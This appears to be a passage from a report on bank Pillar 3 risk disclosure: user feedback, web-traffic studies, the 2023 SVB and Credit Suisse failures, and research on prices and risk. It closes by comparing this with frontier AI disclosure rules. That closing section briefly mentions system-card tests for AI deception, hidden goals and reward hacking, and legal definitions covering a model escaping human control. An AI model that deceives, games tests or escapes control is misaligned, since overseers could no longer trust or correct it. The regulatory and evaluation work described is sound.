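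The Basel Committee's 2015 revision, with its fixed templates, flexible templates and narrative, falls between these two positions. It also met several of the agencies' more specific requests:

| Request by Moody's or S&P, 2009 | Template introduced in 2015 |
|---|---|
| Average default probability, loss rate and risk weight under internal models | CR6 |
| Comparison of expected and actual credit losses | CR9, but only for defaults |
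| Comparison of estimated and actual trading losses | MR4 |
| Reasons for changes in RWA between reports | CR8 |
| Results of the bank's stress tests | None |
| Concentration of loans to single borrowers | None |

Both agencies had also asked for comparable figures in general, so professional users wanted something like the current templates, even if few of them responded to the EBA.

### Comments on machine-readable data

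The Basel Committee's proposal for machine-readable reports gave users another chance to comment, with a deadline of March 2026. The Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP), a membership organisation for people who work in risk management, sent a detailed response. GARP had built its own worldwide Pillar 3 database, mostly from reports that software could not easily read. It uses the data for research and for studies commissioned by financial institutions, and users of the database compare banks and analyse portfolios. Some readers of Pillar 3 reports therefore work at other banks.

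GARP's main difficulty was that banks changed the structure and labels of their tables, which made it very hard to load the data into a system. It also found that banks revised published figures without flagging the change. US banks' data have been machine-readable for years, so GARP could count the revisions. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, 41 banks made 1,555 revisions, an average of 38 per bank. About 250 of these (16%) changed the figure by more than half of its previous value. An analyst who had downloaded the original number would not know that it was out of date.

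GARP therefore wanted a regular file listing all revisions. It also asked the Committee to include CC2 and LI1, the templates that link to the accounts, in the machine-readable data.

UK Finance (2026), the trade association for British banks, opposed the whole proposal. Its members reported that the Pillar 3 reports on their websites typically received very little traffic, and that most users looked at only a few key tables. According to UK Finance, rating agencies said on a call with the Basel Committee in February 2026 that they had successfully used AI tools to extract figures from PDF reports, and that they could ask a bank for data in a more convenient form when they needed it. Because such requests were rare, UK Finance concluded that there was little unmet demand.

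The association has an interest in this conclusion, since it expected large banks to pay millions of pounds for the new system. The number of requests also may not reflect everyone's needs. A rating agency can afford staff to copy figures from PDFs, and a bank will probably answer its questions because the bank needs the rating. A university researcher or a small company with money on deposit has no such relationship with the bank, so it is less likely to ask.

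The agencies' other comment is more damaging to the proposal. According to UK Finance, several users said their main problem was that countries define the same data differently, not that figures are hard to match across PDFs. Hannah (2026), in *CBA submission on Machine-readable Pillar 3 disclosure*, made the same point for Canadian banks, although the banks supported machine-readable data and expected it to make comparing themselves with competitors easier. They also wanted to keep publishing on their own websites, because readers prefer to get the Pillar 3 figures with the quarterly results.

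Gutbrod (2026) was one of the few respondents who cared more about the text than the figures. In *Answer to Request for Consultation on Machine-readable Pillar 3 disclosure*, he argued that numbers are already fairly easy to compare, and that AI would be more useful for comparing matters such as who on a bank's board is responsible for risk. GARP also valued the text but was willing to wait for it, because including it now could delay the figures.

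### Visits to two Slovak banks

Web server records avoid the problem that only interested people answer surveys. Munk, Pilkova and colleagues (2017), in *Pillar 3*, analysed the records of a large commercial bank in Slovakia from 2009 to 2015. They removed requests for images and scripts, as well as visits by search engine robots, and grouped the remaining 10.4 million page requests into visits. They then calculated the percentage of visits that included each section of the website. The first quarter of each year gave these results:

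| First quarter | Information on the banking group | Quarterly Pillar 3 information | Annual reports | Half-yearly Pillar 3 information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 58% | 37% | 26% | 17% |
| 2010 | 39% | 37% | 31% | 4% |
| 2011 | 50% | 29% | 21% | Under 1% |
| 2012 | 46% | 21% | 17% | 8% |
| 2013 | 48% | 25% | 19% | 4% |
| 2014 | 46% | 24% | 17% | Under 1% |
| 2015 | 46% | 24% | 16% | Under 1% |

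The percentages look high because they cover only the part of the website about the bank itself, not the parts about its accounts, loans and cards. They don't mean that a quarter of the bank's online customers read Pillar 3 information.

Some of the percentages also seem to rest on very few visits. Those for early 2012 are all multiples of 1/24 (20.83% is 5/24, for example, and 45.83% is 11/24), which suggests there were only 24 visits. The figures for 2010, 2011 and 2013 likewise fit totals of 54, 28 and 52 visits. If those totals are right, the share for quarterly Pillar 3 information fell from 20 of 54 visits in 2010 to five of 24 in 2012, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

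#### Was there a season for reading?

To compare the quarters, Munk and colleagues looked at sections and combinations of sections, such as Pillar 3 information together with annual reports. They calculated what percentage of these appeared in at least 1% of visits:

| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 64% | 45% | 39% | 45% |
| 2010 | 41% | 39% | 23% | 20% |
| 2011 | 18% | 39% | 20% | 23% |
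| 2012 | 27% | 23% | 16% | 16% |
| 2013 | 20% | 30% | 23% | 30% |
| 2014 | 14% | 20% | 23% | 18% |
| 2015 | 11% | 18% | 16% | 16% |

They concluded that interest was highest in the first quarter, when banks publish their annual results, and that it declined after the financial crisis. The table shows the decline, but the seasonal pattern is weak. Interest differed significantly between quarters only from 2009 to 2011, and in 2011 the first quarter had the lowest figure of the year.

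The measure also reflects how varied people's reading was, not how many people were reading. If a thousand visitors all opened the same Pillar 3 page and nothing else, the score would be low. But with only 24 visits, a single visitor who opened an unusual combination of pages would push the score above the 1% threshold.

#### A second bank

A follow-up study, *Pillar 3* (Pilková, Munk and colleagues, 2021), used more than 35 million page requests from another Slovak bank, covering 2016 to 2018. This time the data included the pages for ordinary customers, so the results better show how small the Pillar 3 readership was. In the first quarter of 2018, 94% of visits included the pages on products and services. Fewer than 0.1% included the disclosures that Pillar 3 requires, and fewer than 0.3% included related information, such as annual reports and ratings. The last two shares were somewhat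 higher later in the year but stayed below 1%.

Visitors who opened one of the two Pillar 3 sections were 235 times as likely as the average visitor to open the other. This suggests that the few people who read the required disclosures had a specific purpose, and were not customers who had clicked on the wrong link.

Pilková and colleagues found no significant difference between quarters in any of the three years, and no trend from year to year. In their summary they describe interest as highest in the first quarter of each year, but their own results for 2012 to 2018 do not support this. They also concluded that earlier revisions of Pillar 3 had not noticeably increased interest. However, their data are a poor test of the templates, which were still new.

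#### What web records miss

Two banks in one country are a small sample, and Slovak banks are unusual because foreign banking groups own most of the sector. A professional investor would normally buy the parent company's shares or bonds and read the parent's Pillar 3 report. The visitors to the Slovak websites were mainly customers. Some had good reason to worry about their bank, because more than 40% of the money on deposit in Slovakia was uninsured. But visitors looked at information on the banking group more often than at Pillar 3 reports, perhaps because they expected the parent to rescue its subsidiary.

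Counting visits can also greatly understate how many people use the data. If a company like S&P downloads a report once and passes the figures on to a thousand clients, the bank's server records one visit. The Slovak studies removed search engine robots from their counts, which was sensible at the time, but excluding all software now would also miss analysts who have an AI system collect the reports.

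*Understanding the patterns of information-seeking behaviour related to pillar 3 disclosures*, a later manuscript submitted to *PeerJ Computer Science*, uses Google Trends instead of server records to track how the popularity of search terms changed in Slovakia, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland from 2007 to 2022. Search activity was highest in Poland, and it rose in the first and fourth quarters. Search data cover many more people than the records of two banks, but they are less direct evidence of reading. Someone who searches for a bank's annual report may be an investor, a student or a job applicant, and may never open the document.

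### March 2023

If people pay more attention to banks' finances when they are worried, as the Slovak figures for 2009 suggest, the best time to look for an effect of disclosure is a crisis. In March 2023, two large banks collapsed within ten days. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian lender to technology companies, failed on 10 March. On 19 March the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over its rival Credit Suisse. Both had recently published capital ratios far above the minimum:

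| | Silicon Valley Bank | Credit Suisse |
|---|---|---|
| CET1 ratio, end of 2022 | About 12% | 14.1% |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Not required | 144% (average for the fourth quarter) |
| Pillar 3 format | US disclosure tables | Swiss version of the Basel templates |
| Bad news already public | Large unrealised losses on bonds | Heavy losses and withdrawals |
| Trigger of the final run | Sale of bonds at a loss and a plan to raise capital | Largest shareholder ruled out investing more |

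The liquidity coverage ratio compares a bank's liquid assets with the money it could lose in 30 days of stress, and the minimum is normally 100%.

#### Silicon Valley Bank

SVB had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds while interest rates were low. When rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. Accounting rules allow a bank to leave such losses off its balance sheet if it intends to hold the bonds until they mature. But SVB had to state the bonds' market value in its annual report, which it published on 24 February 2023. The market value was about $15 billion below the value on the balance sheet, and shareholders' equity was about $16 billion. Readers could therefore work out that SVB would lose almost all its equity if it had to sell the bonds.

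The same report showed that more than $150 billion of the bank's $173 billion in deposits was uninsured. SVB was therefore exposed both to losses on its bonds and to a run that could force it to sell them.

KM1 would not have shown the problem, because its CET1 ratio leaves out losses on bonds that a bank holds to maturity. US rules also let SVB leave out losses on other bonds that it might sell, but including these would have lowered the ratio by less than two percentage points. The US tables, which apply to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, require some information on interest rate risk, but a bank can show the effect on its earnings instead of on its value.

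The Basel standard requires banks to show both in a template called IRRBB1. Readers might have seen the risk there, but the template's figures depend on the bank's own assumptions about how long depositors will keep their money in place. In its April 2023 review of the failure, the Federal Reserve found that SVB had changed such assumptions in 2022, which made its interest rate risk look smaller.

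Information was more clearly missing on liquidity, because SVB was exempt from the liquidity coverage ratio and did not publish one. The Federal Reserve estimated that, under the stricter rules in force before 2019, the bank's liquid assets would have been about 9% short of the requirement in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. A published ratio below 100% would have been an obvious warning, although SVB would probably have held more liquid assets if it had been subject to the requirement.

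Some investors had noticed the bond losses. In January 2023, one of them, William C. Martin, used figures from an earlier quarterly report to warn on Twitter that the losses were about as large as the bank's equity. But Moody's, which had told the EBA how much it used Pillar 3, still rated SVB's parent company A3, well within investment grade. It lowered the rating by one step on 8 March, the day SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. On 9 March customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next day.

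Most depositors, then, reacted to the announcement and to each other rather than to the annual report, which showed a much larger loss and had been public for almost two weeks. This may be partly because few companies analyse a bank account as they would an investment. Companies that expected a rescue were also right. The US government protected all of SVB's deposits, including the uninsured ones, so companies that had never read the bank's reports lost no deposits as a result.

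#### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse published far more. Swiss rules required it to complete KM1 and a detailed liquidity template every quarter. Its average liquidity coverage ratio fell sharply, from 192% in the third quarter of 2022 to 144% in the fourth, but was still well above the minimum.

Other public information was more alarming. In November 2022 Credit Suisse disclosed that withdrawals had pushed some of its subsidiaries below their liquidity requirements. In February 2023 it reported an annual loss of CHF 7.3 billion and a fall in customer deposits of CHF 138 billion, more than a third, in the fourth quarter. On 14 March it published its delayed annual report and admitted material weaknesses in its controls over financial reporting. The next day its largest shareholder, Saudi National Bank, ruled out putting in more money, and the share price fell by 24%.

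Depositors probably had not overlooked this information, since many had already left. They were reacting to years of losses and scandals, for which the KM1 template has no row. KM1 could show that Credit Suisse had enough capital and liquid assets under the rules, as it apparently did at the end of 2022, but not how many of the remaining customers would leave in the following weeks.

The crucial information on SVB's bond losses was public but went largely unused, and the bank's exemption from the liquidity rules deprived readers of a second warning. Credit Suisse's customers did act on public information, but the standard ratios gave them little reason to do so. Better templates could have helped more at SVB than at Credit Suisse, if someone had read them before 8 March. Even then, end-of-December figures would have been almost ten weeks old when the run on SVB began.

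## Do disclosures change prices, trading or forecasts?

A Pillar 3 report can affect people who never read it. If one fund manager finds bad news in it and sells the bank's shares, the price may fall for every investor. Researchers have therefore looked for the effects of disclosure in share and bond prices, trading costs and analysts' forecasts. Economic theory gives reasons to expect benefits, harm or no effect.

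### Why sound banks might publish voluntarily

Suppose the shares of five banks are worth $100, $90, $80, $70 and $60, and investors know these values but not which bank has which. If all the banks stay silent, investors pay the average of $80 for each share, so the best bank gains $20 a share by proving its value. The average of the other four is then $75, so the second-best bank gains $15 a share by doing the same. This continues until only the weakest bank is silent and investors can infer its value, so every value becomes known without a law requiring disclosure.

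If publishing has a cost, the process can stop early. Here the cost is $6 per share:

| True value | Price if the bank and all weaker ones stay silent | Gain from publishing | Gain after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $80 | $20 | $14 |
| $90 | $75 | $15 | $9 |
| $80 | $70 | $10 | $4 |
| $70 | $65 | $5 | –$1 |
| $60 | $60 | $0 | –$6 |

The two weakest banks now stay silent, and investors pay $65 for both. Silence like this is the usual argument for making disclosure compulsory. As *Mandatory disclosures* (Dasgupta, 2021) summarises it, other people benefit greatly from knowing that a bank is fragile, but the bank gains little by telling them.

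Voluntary disclosure can also fail because investors cannot check what a bank publishes or don't know whether a bank that publishes nothing has anything to report. Calver and Owladi add that a bank may not know how it compares with its competitors, and may fear that publishing will make its funding more expensive.

A "Pillar 2 requirement" is the extra capital that a supervisor demands from an individual bank, and a high one indicates that the supervisor considers the bank risky. Beyer and Dautović report in *Bank transparency and market efficiency* that only 69% of the 120 largest supervised banks in the euro area published this figure before January 2020, some of them because the law on market abuse obliged them to. Among the banks that did not publish it, those with higher requirements had lower funding costs, so investors evidently did not assume the worst about banks that withheld the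 figure.

### Why a common format needs coordination

Banks that are willing to publish may still produce reports that nobody can compare. Suppose two banks sort their loans into different categories. Switching to a common format would cost each bank €2 million, and comparable reports would save each €5 million in funding costs. Each gains €3 million if both switch, but a bank that switches alone loses €2 million because the reports still can't be compared. A bank that expects its competitor to keep its current format will therefore keep its own.

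An industry association could solve this problem by announcing a format, since both banks want the same outcome. The problem is harder to solve if one bank is weaker and comparison would raise its funding costs. That bank would refuse to switch even if it knew the other would. A compulsory template would then make the weaker bank worse off, which may be what market discipline requires.

### How disclosure can do harm

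Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, explain why disclosing more about banks can do harm. Managers behave differently when they know what outsiders will see, and depositors care about what other depositors will do. A single investor choosing a share, by contrast, is never worse off with more information, because she can ignore it. Goldstein and Sapra favour publishing the results of supervisors' stress tests, but they identify four possible harms, most of which could also arise from Pillar 3.

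#### Less insurance between banks

Banks can insure each other against losses only while nobody knows which of them will lose. Suppose a bank fails if its assets are worth less than 100. One bank has 110 and another has 94, but neither knows which it is. If they agree to split their combined assets equally, each ends up with 102 and survives. If a supervisor publishes the two figures before they agree, the stronger bank has no reason to share and the weaker one fails.

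In bad times, some disclosure is better than none. If three banks have 110, 90 and 70, their average of 90 is too low for sharing to save them all. If a supervisor announces only that the first two average 100, those two can share and survive. Publishing all three figures would save only the first. Goldstein and Sapra therefore recommend partial disclosure in bad times, such as broad grades that group banks of different strength. A Pillar 3 template instead shows each bank's own figures.

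#### Runs

A depositor who fears a run has to guess what other depositors believe, and a published figure is a good guide because they can all see it. Goldstein and Sapra use a model by Morris and Shin in which each person combines private and public information:

Weight on private information = β(1 − r) ÷ [β(1 − r) + α]

Here β is the precision of private information, α is the precision of public information, and r measures how much people want to match what others do, from 0 to 1. If both kinds of information are equally precise and r is 0, each gets a weight of 50%. If r is 0.8, private information gets 17% and public information gets 83%, even though they are still equally precise. An imprecise published figure can then cause withdrawals that the bank's condition does not justify.

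Lenders in Argentina behaved in a similar way. In 1998 the country's public credit register began to include people and firms with debts below $200,000, which added 540,000 borrowers. Lenders that already had negative information about one of these borrowers cut their lending to that borrower after the announcement. They had learned nothing new, but apparently expected other lenders to see the information and withdraw.

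Goldstein and Sapra conclude that precision matters most for banks with many small creditors who can withdraw their money quickly. This is a reason for caution about ratios based on internal models, since banks with similar borrowers can produce quite different estimates.

#### Less private research

An analyst who spends weeks estimating a bank's losses can profit from the estimate only if others don't already have it. If the bank publishes the figure, the analyst may stop following the bank, and investors lose whatever else the analyst would have found.

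Heitz and Wheeler, in *Bank Stress Test Disclosures, Private Information Production, and Price Informativeness*, found some evidence that disclosure can reduce analyst coverage. From 2015 to 2017, US banks with assets of $10–50 billion had to publish some of the results of their own stress tests. The number of analysts following these banks fell by about 5%, mainly because experienced analysts left.

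Disclosure can also have the opposite effect, because fewer unknowns make trading less risky, so investors may act more readily on what they have found out themselves. Goldstein and Sapra expect disclosure to help most on subjects where outsiders have no information of their own. Much of what Pillar 3 reveals about internal models probably belongs in this category.

#### Short-term decisions

Frequent reporting can encourage managers to choose loans that look good early. Suppose one loan portfolio earns 10 in the first year and 2 in the second, while another earns 3 and then 12. The second portfolio earns more in total, but investors who cannot tell the two apart may take high early earnings as a sign of quality. Managers whose shareholders plan to sell soon may then choose the first.

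Banks more often object that disclosure helps their competitors, which is why the Basel Committee lets them withhold some proprietary information. Goldstein and Sapra consider this a weak argument from society's point of view, because the competitors gain roughly what the bank loses.

Publishing only totals for the whole banking system would reduce all four harms, but investors could not tell from them which banks are risky. If regulators publish results for individual banks, Goldstein and Sapra recommend adding details of each bank's exposures so that outsiders can make their own calculations. Banks already publish many such details under Pillar 3.

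### How an event study works

Many of the empirical studies test whether prices move when a report appears. Researchers identify the day the information became public, then estimate how the price would have moved without it, for example from the prices of similar banks. The difference between the actual and estimated price movements is called the abnormal return.

Suppose a bank's share price rises by 1.5% on the day it publishes its Pillar 3 report, while other banks' shares rise by 0.9%. The difference, 0.6 percentage points, is the bank's abnormal return. Chance could easily explain that return for a single bank if its abnormal returns typically vary by two points from day to day. But if the average across 100 unrelated reports is also 0.6 points, chance is an unlikely explanation, because the typical error of that average is 0.2 points (2 ÷ √100).

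An event study measures surprise, and a report can be useful without surprising anyone. There are several reasons why a Pillar 3 report might show no effect:

- The bank published its capital ratio in its annual accounts three weeks earlier, so the price already reflects it.
- The report and the accounts came out on the same day, and the researcher cannot separate their effects.
- Good news at some banks and bad news at others cancel out in the average.
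- The report confirmed what investors already believed.

### Share prices in Australia and Europe

Australian banks provide better conditions for an event study because they publish Pillar 3 reports every quarter, including quarters when they don't release their main financial results. In its report for the quarter ending in June 2019, for example, ANZ (2019) announced a CET1 ratio of 11.8%, about 0.3 percentage points higher than three months before. Its charge for bad loans was A$209 million, close to the quarterly average for the previous half-year. But ANZ released a set of charts and an update on its home loans at the same time, so even this case doesn't isolate the effect of the Pillar 3 report.

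Parwada, Ruenzi and Sahgal (2013), as summarised by Dasgupta, found that investors in Australian banks reacted positively when a Pillar 3 report showed that capital had risen and negatively when it showed that credit quality had fallen. At the time, most European banks published Pillar 3 reports once a year, after their annual reports, and their share prices did not respond to them. The Australian reports were more frequent and more independent of the accounts, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences explains the reaction.

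One study found that investors in Australian banks paid attention to total credit exposure but ignored changes in risk-weighted assets (RWA). This raises doubts about how much space Pillar 3 gives to RWA. Investors may have distrusted the figure, or they may not have known whether a fall came from safer loans or a changed model. The study predates template CR8, in which banks explain such changes.

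APRA later required banks to publish more detailed information on their capital in time for the release of their normal financial statements, according to Banking Day's *Pillar 3 reports needed sooner*. This lets readers use both documents together but makes the effect of Pillar 3 harder to isolate.

### Bond prices

Bondholders should care more about a bank's risks than shareholders do, because they share the losses if the bank fails but not the profits if a gamble succeeds. Dasgupta tested how they reacted to the reports that large banks published in 2018. Dasgupta started with the world's 100 largest banks, but only 50 had suitable bonds with enough US trading data. After comparing each bond's return with a benchmark bond's and adjusting for differences in volatility, Dasgupta found that the reports had no detectable effect on returns.

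The choice of date limits what we can conclude from this finding. Dasgupta used the day a bank published its financial results or presented them to the press and analysts, whichever was earlier. If the bank's Pillar 3 report came out much later, the test missed any reaction to it. If it came out on the same day, bondholders did not react to the report and the financial results combined, so the lack of reaction was not specific to Pillar 3.

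A more likely explanation is that all these banks were very large and 2018 was a fairly calm year. When a bank has far more capital than it needs, a slightly lower ratio hardly changes a bondholder's chance of repayment. Investors may also have expected governments to rescue banks of this size. The bonds of a small, weak bank might have reacted differently.

### Reactions to new disclosure rules

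Researchers can test how investors react to news that banks will have to publish more, before any reports appear. *Market reaction to EU CRD IV regulation in the banking industry*, by Longo, Fabrizi and Parbonetti, examined 15 official announcements made between 2011 and 2013 about CRD IV, the EU directive that accompanied the new capital rules after the financial crisis. The sample was 145 listed European banks.

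On average, the banks' share prices fell relative to what Longo and colleagues would otherwise have expected. The reaction was stronger for large, complex and less transparent banks, and in countries more exposed to government debt problems. Longo and colleagues interpret this reaction as a sign that shareholders expected to bear the costs of transparency.

However, the same package introduced stricter rules on capital and liquidity, which shareholders may have disliked much more. Longo and colleagues found no reaction to announcements that concerned only a new disclosure, a country-by-country report on matters such as tax. This suggests the capital and liquidity rules caused the fall, though a report on tax is quite different from a report on credit risk.

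A fall in share prices would not prove that disclosure was harmful. If creditors can see a bank's risks better and charge for them, shareholders may lose because funding those risks costs more, which is the market discipline that disclosure is meant to create.

### Forecasts

Share analysts forecast banks' profits, so their errors are another test of whether disclosure is informative. *Information effects of the Basel bank capital and risk pillar 3 disclosures* (Niessen-Ruenzi, Parwada and Ruenzi, 2015) compared analysts' research on Australian banks before and after Pillar 3. Forecasts became more accurate, but share prices reacted less to them.

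The two results are consistent. Pillar 3 seems to have given analysts useful information that only banks and regulators had before, but other investors received it at the same time, so they learned less from analysts' forecasts. The evidence does not establish this explanation, though. Pillar 3 started in Australia around the time of the financial crisis, so forecasts may also have improved because banks' profits became easier to predict as the crisis passed.

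The improvement in Australia is consistent with the loss of analysts that Heitz and Wheeler found in the United States, because fewer analysts can make better forecasts if each has better data. Investors could still be worse off if the analysts who left were the ones most likely to notice something missing from the published figures.

Sabiwalsky (2012), another study that Dasgupta summarises, used Pillar 3 data to forecast how much banks' share prices would fluctuate. The data helped to rank banks by risk better than chance, but did not make the forecasts more accurate. Similarly, banks' own models differ less in how they rank borrowers than in the level of risk they estimate.

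### Trading costs

A dealer might buy a bank's shares at $9.99 and sell them at $10.01. The two-cent difference, called the bid-ask spread, pays for the dealer's work and for the risk of trading with someone who knows more about the bank. If disclosure reduces that person's advantage, the spread should narrow.

*The Impact of Pillar 3 Disclosures on Asymmetric Information and Liquidity* (Parwada, Lau and Ruenzi, 2015) covers the 54 largest banks in Australia, Canada, India, Singapore, South Africa and the United Kingdom. It reports that spreads narrowed in every country except Singapore and South Africa after Pillar 3 was introduced, but describes the evidence as preliminary.

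The sample covers six countries, so one local event is less likely to explain the result, but spreads also change with market volatility and trading technology. The two exceptions could reflect weaker enforcement, a different starting point or small national samples, since 54 banks across six countries is an average of nine per country.

### Share values and funding costs

Value-relevance studies test whether information helps to explain differences in share prices over a longer period than the few days examined in an event study. *The Value Relevance of Risk Disclosure* uses 509 annual observations of banks listed in London, Paris, Frankfurt, Madrid and Milan from 2007 to 2014. Earnings per share and the book value of equity per share together explained 41% of the variation in share prices.

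The researchers then added a disclosure score based on 24 items, nine qualitative and 15 quantitative. A bank got one point for each item it published, and the average bank published 68% of them. Banks with higher scores had higher share prices, after allowing for earnings and other differences between banks and countries. The share of bad loans became statistically relevant to the price only when the score was included.

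This is weaker evidence for Pillar 3 than it first appears. The items came from the notes to the annual accounts, not from Pillar 3 reports, though the accounting standard IFRS 7 requires much of the same information in those notes. A bank also gets a point for disclosing an item however good or bad the figure is. Investors may value openness, but it is equally possible that well-run banks both publish more and have higher share prices.

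#### One figure from the supervisor

Beyer and Dautović have newer evidence from the period when some euro area banks published their Pillar 2 requirement and others did not. They combined a hand-collected record of disclosures from 2017 to 2020 with supervisory data up to early 2020. They estimate that publishing the requirement reduced a bank's funding costs by 11.5% on average. A bank that would otherwise have paid 1% interest would pay about 0.89%, saving roughly €1.15 million a year per €1 billion of funding.

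The safest quarter of banks benefited most from publication. These banks had requirements below 1.5% of risk-weighted assets, and their funding costs were 31.1% lower if they published the figure. Investors apparently used it to tell safe banks from risky ones, as the theory of market discipline predicts.

The main difficulty is that banks could often choose whether to publish. Beyer and Dautović allow for permanent differences between banks and test whether stronger banks were more likely to publish. But a bank may start publishing just when its condition improves, and its funding would then become cheaper anyway. The effect for the safest banks is also surprisingly large, given that Beyer and Dautović measure the interest paid on all of a bank's liabilities, which normally changes slowly because much of the debt is old.

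Since June 2021, all EU banks have had to publish the requirement, so a bank can no longer gain by publishing when others do not. Compulsory publication could even raise funding costs for the riskiest banks. Not every bank can therefore expect the 11.5% saving from a disclosure rule.

### The tone of the reports

Pillar 3 reports also contain text, and a bank may describe the same risks more optimistically in its annual report. d'Arcy, Dong and colleagues, in *Is Risk Disclosure in Banks' Pillar 3 Reporting Informative?*, compared 462 pairs of reports by European banks from 2008 to 2021. They used a list of positive and negative banking words to measure whether each report was more optimistic than the previous year's, then tested whether the change in tone matched the change in the bank's capital adequacy.

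Overall, the tone of Pillar 3 reports was only weakly related to capital adequacy. A more optimistic Pillar 3 report tended to go with better capital adequacy, especially if the annual report had also become more optimistic. A more pessimistic one gave readers little information. D'Arcy and colleagues had expected an optimistic annual report to obscure the message of a pessimistic Pillar 3 report, but they found evidence of this only before the Basel Committee introduced templates in 2015.

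After 2015, the tone of Pillar 3 reports became less informative in general. This may not hurt readers, because if a template gives the figures in a fixed place, a bank's choice of words matters less, and so does its ability to mislead with them. But the study measures whether the text contained information about capital, not whether investors used it.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, because they tested different things:

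| Test | When or how the information appeared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices, Australia | Quarterly, partly between financial results | Reaction to capital and credit quality |
| Share prices, Europe | Annually, after the annual report | No reaction |
| Bond prices, 50 large banks | On or near the day of the financial results | No reaction |
| Bid-ask spreads, six countries | Before and after Pillar 3 began | Narrower in four countries |
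| Funding costs, euro area | A supervisory figure that some banks kept secret | Lower for banks that published |

Prices or funding costs responded where investors learned something new, and the event studies found no response where investors had probably already learned most of it from the accounts. Timing is therefore the simplest explanation for the difference between Australia and Europe. Frequency may matter mainly because more frequent Pillar 3 reports come out before the accounts more often.

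The choice of method also affects the findings. An event study can miss a benefit that builds slowly as investors learn to use the reports. Comparing spreads or funding costs over several years can detect such a benefit, but it can also pick up unrelated changes in the economy.

National supervision could explain some of the remaining differences. D'Arcy and colleagues found that consistent optimism in the two reports was more informative when standard formats were combined with supervision by a central bank. They also cite Bischof and colleagues, who found that banks disclosed substantially more when Pillar 3 was introduced, even if accounting rules already required similar information. The increase was larger where bank supervisors had more resources. The same rule may therefore have different effects in different countries.

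None of these studies isolates the effect of fixed templates. Most of the positive results on Pillar 3 come from the years when banks could choose their own layout. They support regular disclosure of new information, but they don't show that investors react more strongly when it appears in a prescribed format.

### Do banks take less risk?

The evidence so far concerns what investors know and what they charge, not whether banks make safer loans as a result. Here too, theory suggests that disclosure could make lending safer or riskier.

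Suppose a better risk management system would cut a bank's chance of failing from 2% to 1%. If uninsured depositors have $100 in the bank and would lose all of it in a failure, their expected loss falls by $1, so they should accept about $1 less in interest. If the system costs $0.80, it is then worth buying. But if depositors cannot see the improvement, they will not accept less interest, and the bank has less reason to pay for the system.

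Vauhkonen (2009), in *Bank safety under Basel II capital requirements*, models competition between banks when Pillar 3 disclosures reveal the quality of their risk management. In the model, stricter disclosure can make banks safer and higher capital requirements more effective. With strict disclosure, banks may also be safer under the simple standardised approach than under internal ratings. These results depend on outsiders being able to recognise good risk management, but the figures and descriptions in real Pillar 3 reports can be hard to interpret.

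*The Leverage Effect of Bank Disclosures* (Koenig, Laux and Pothier) shows how disclosure could instead increase risk. Uninsured lenders who understand a bank better charge it lower interest, and the bank may respond by borrowing more. Short-term lenders can also leave before the bank fails, so more of the loss falls on the deposit insurer. In 2008, about 70% of the deposits withdrawn from large US commercial banks were uninsured, although most of the banks' funding came from insured deposits.

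In this model, disclosure reduces risk at a given level of debt but also encourages the bank to take on more debt. The total effect on risk depends on which of these effects is stronger. Tight capital requirements or insurance premiums that rise with a bank's debt can prevent the extra borrowing. A bank with capital well above its requirements has more room to borrow, so Koenig and colleagues' concern applies particularly to banks that look strong in KM1.

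There is less direct evidence on behaviour than on prices. d'Arcy and colleagues cite Lobo and colleagues (2024), who found that banks took significantly less risk after adopting the accounting standard IFRS 7, particularly where enforcement was strict. Because IFRS 7 and Pillar 3 overlap, this is evidence for risk disclosure in general. But IFRS 7 took effect in 2007, shortly before the financial crisis gave banks other reasons to reduce their risks. The larger effect under strict enforcement makes the crisis a less likely explanation, unless countries with strict enforcement also responded differently to the crisis.

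An older study, Baumann and Nier's *Disclosure, Volatility, and Transparency* (2004), covered banks from 31 markets and found that those disclosing more had less volatile share prices. These banks may have taken less risk, or investors may have had fewer surprises about the same risks.

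## What frontier AI developers must publish, and in what format

Banks publish KM1 every quarter, using the same rows each time. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no equivalent form. A developer's main public account of a model's risks is the system card, a document it releases with the model and organises as it chooses. System cards were voluntary at first. The European Union and California now require developers to publish certain information about their models, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027.

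### System cards

A system card, which some developers call a model card or model report, describes what a model can do, how the developer tested it, what risks the tests revealed and what safeguards the developer added. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, two models it released in May 2025, has about 120 pages. It covers:

- the training data, in a short general description
- how the models respond to harmful requests
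- attacks on the models while they use a computer or write code
- signs of deception or hidden goals
- the possible welfare of the model itself
- "reward hacking", in which a model passes a test without doing the task properly
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and the level of protection Anthropic chose as a result

Some results are numerical. In one trial, people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, while those who could also use Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. Each group had only about ten people, so the averages are imprecise. Other developers are free to run a different trial or none.

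Researchers at Google proposed the model card in 2018 as a one- or two-page summary with test results for different groups of people. The "system card" that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023 was much longer and also covered the safeguards around the model.

### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the act applies to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

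Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must contain seven items:

1. The developer's website
2. A way for people to contact the developer
3. The model's release date
4. The languages it supports
5. The kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
6. Its intended uses
7. General restrictions on its use

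A reader could easily put these items for 20 models into one table, but the table would contain almost nothing about risk. Only large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their own safety framework. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime by the model, or the model's escape from human control.

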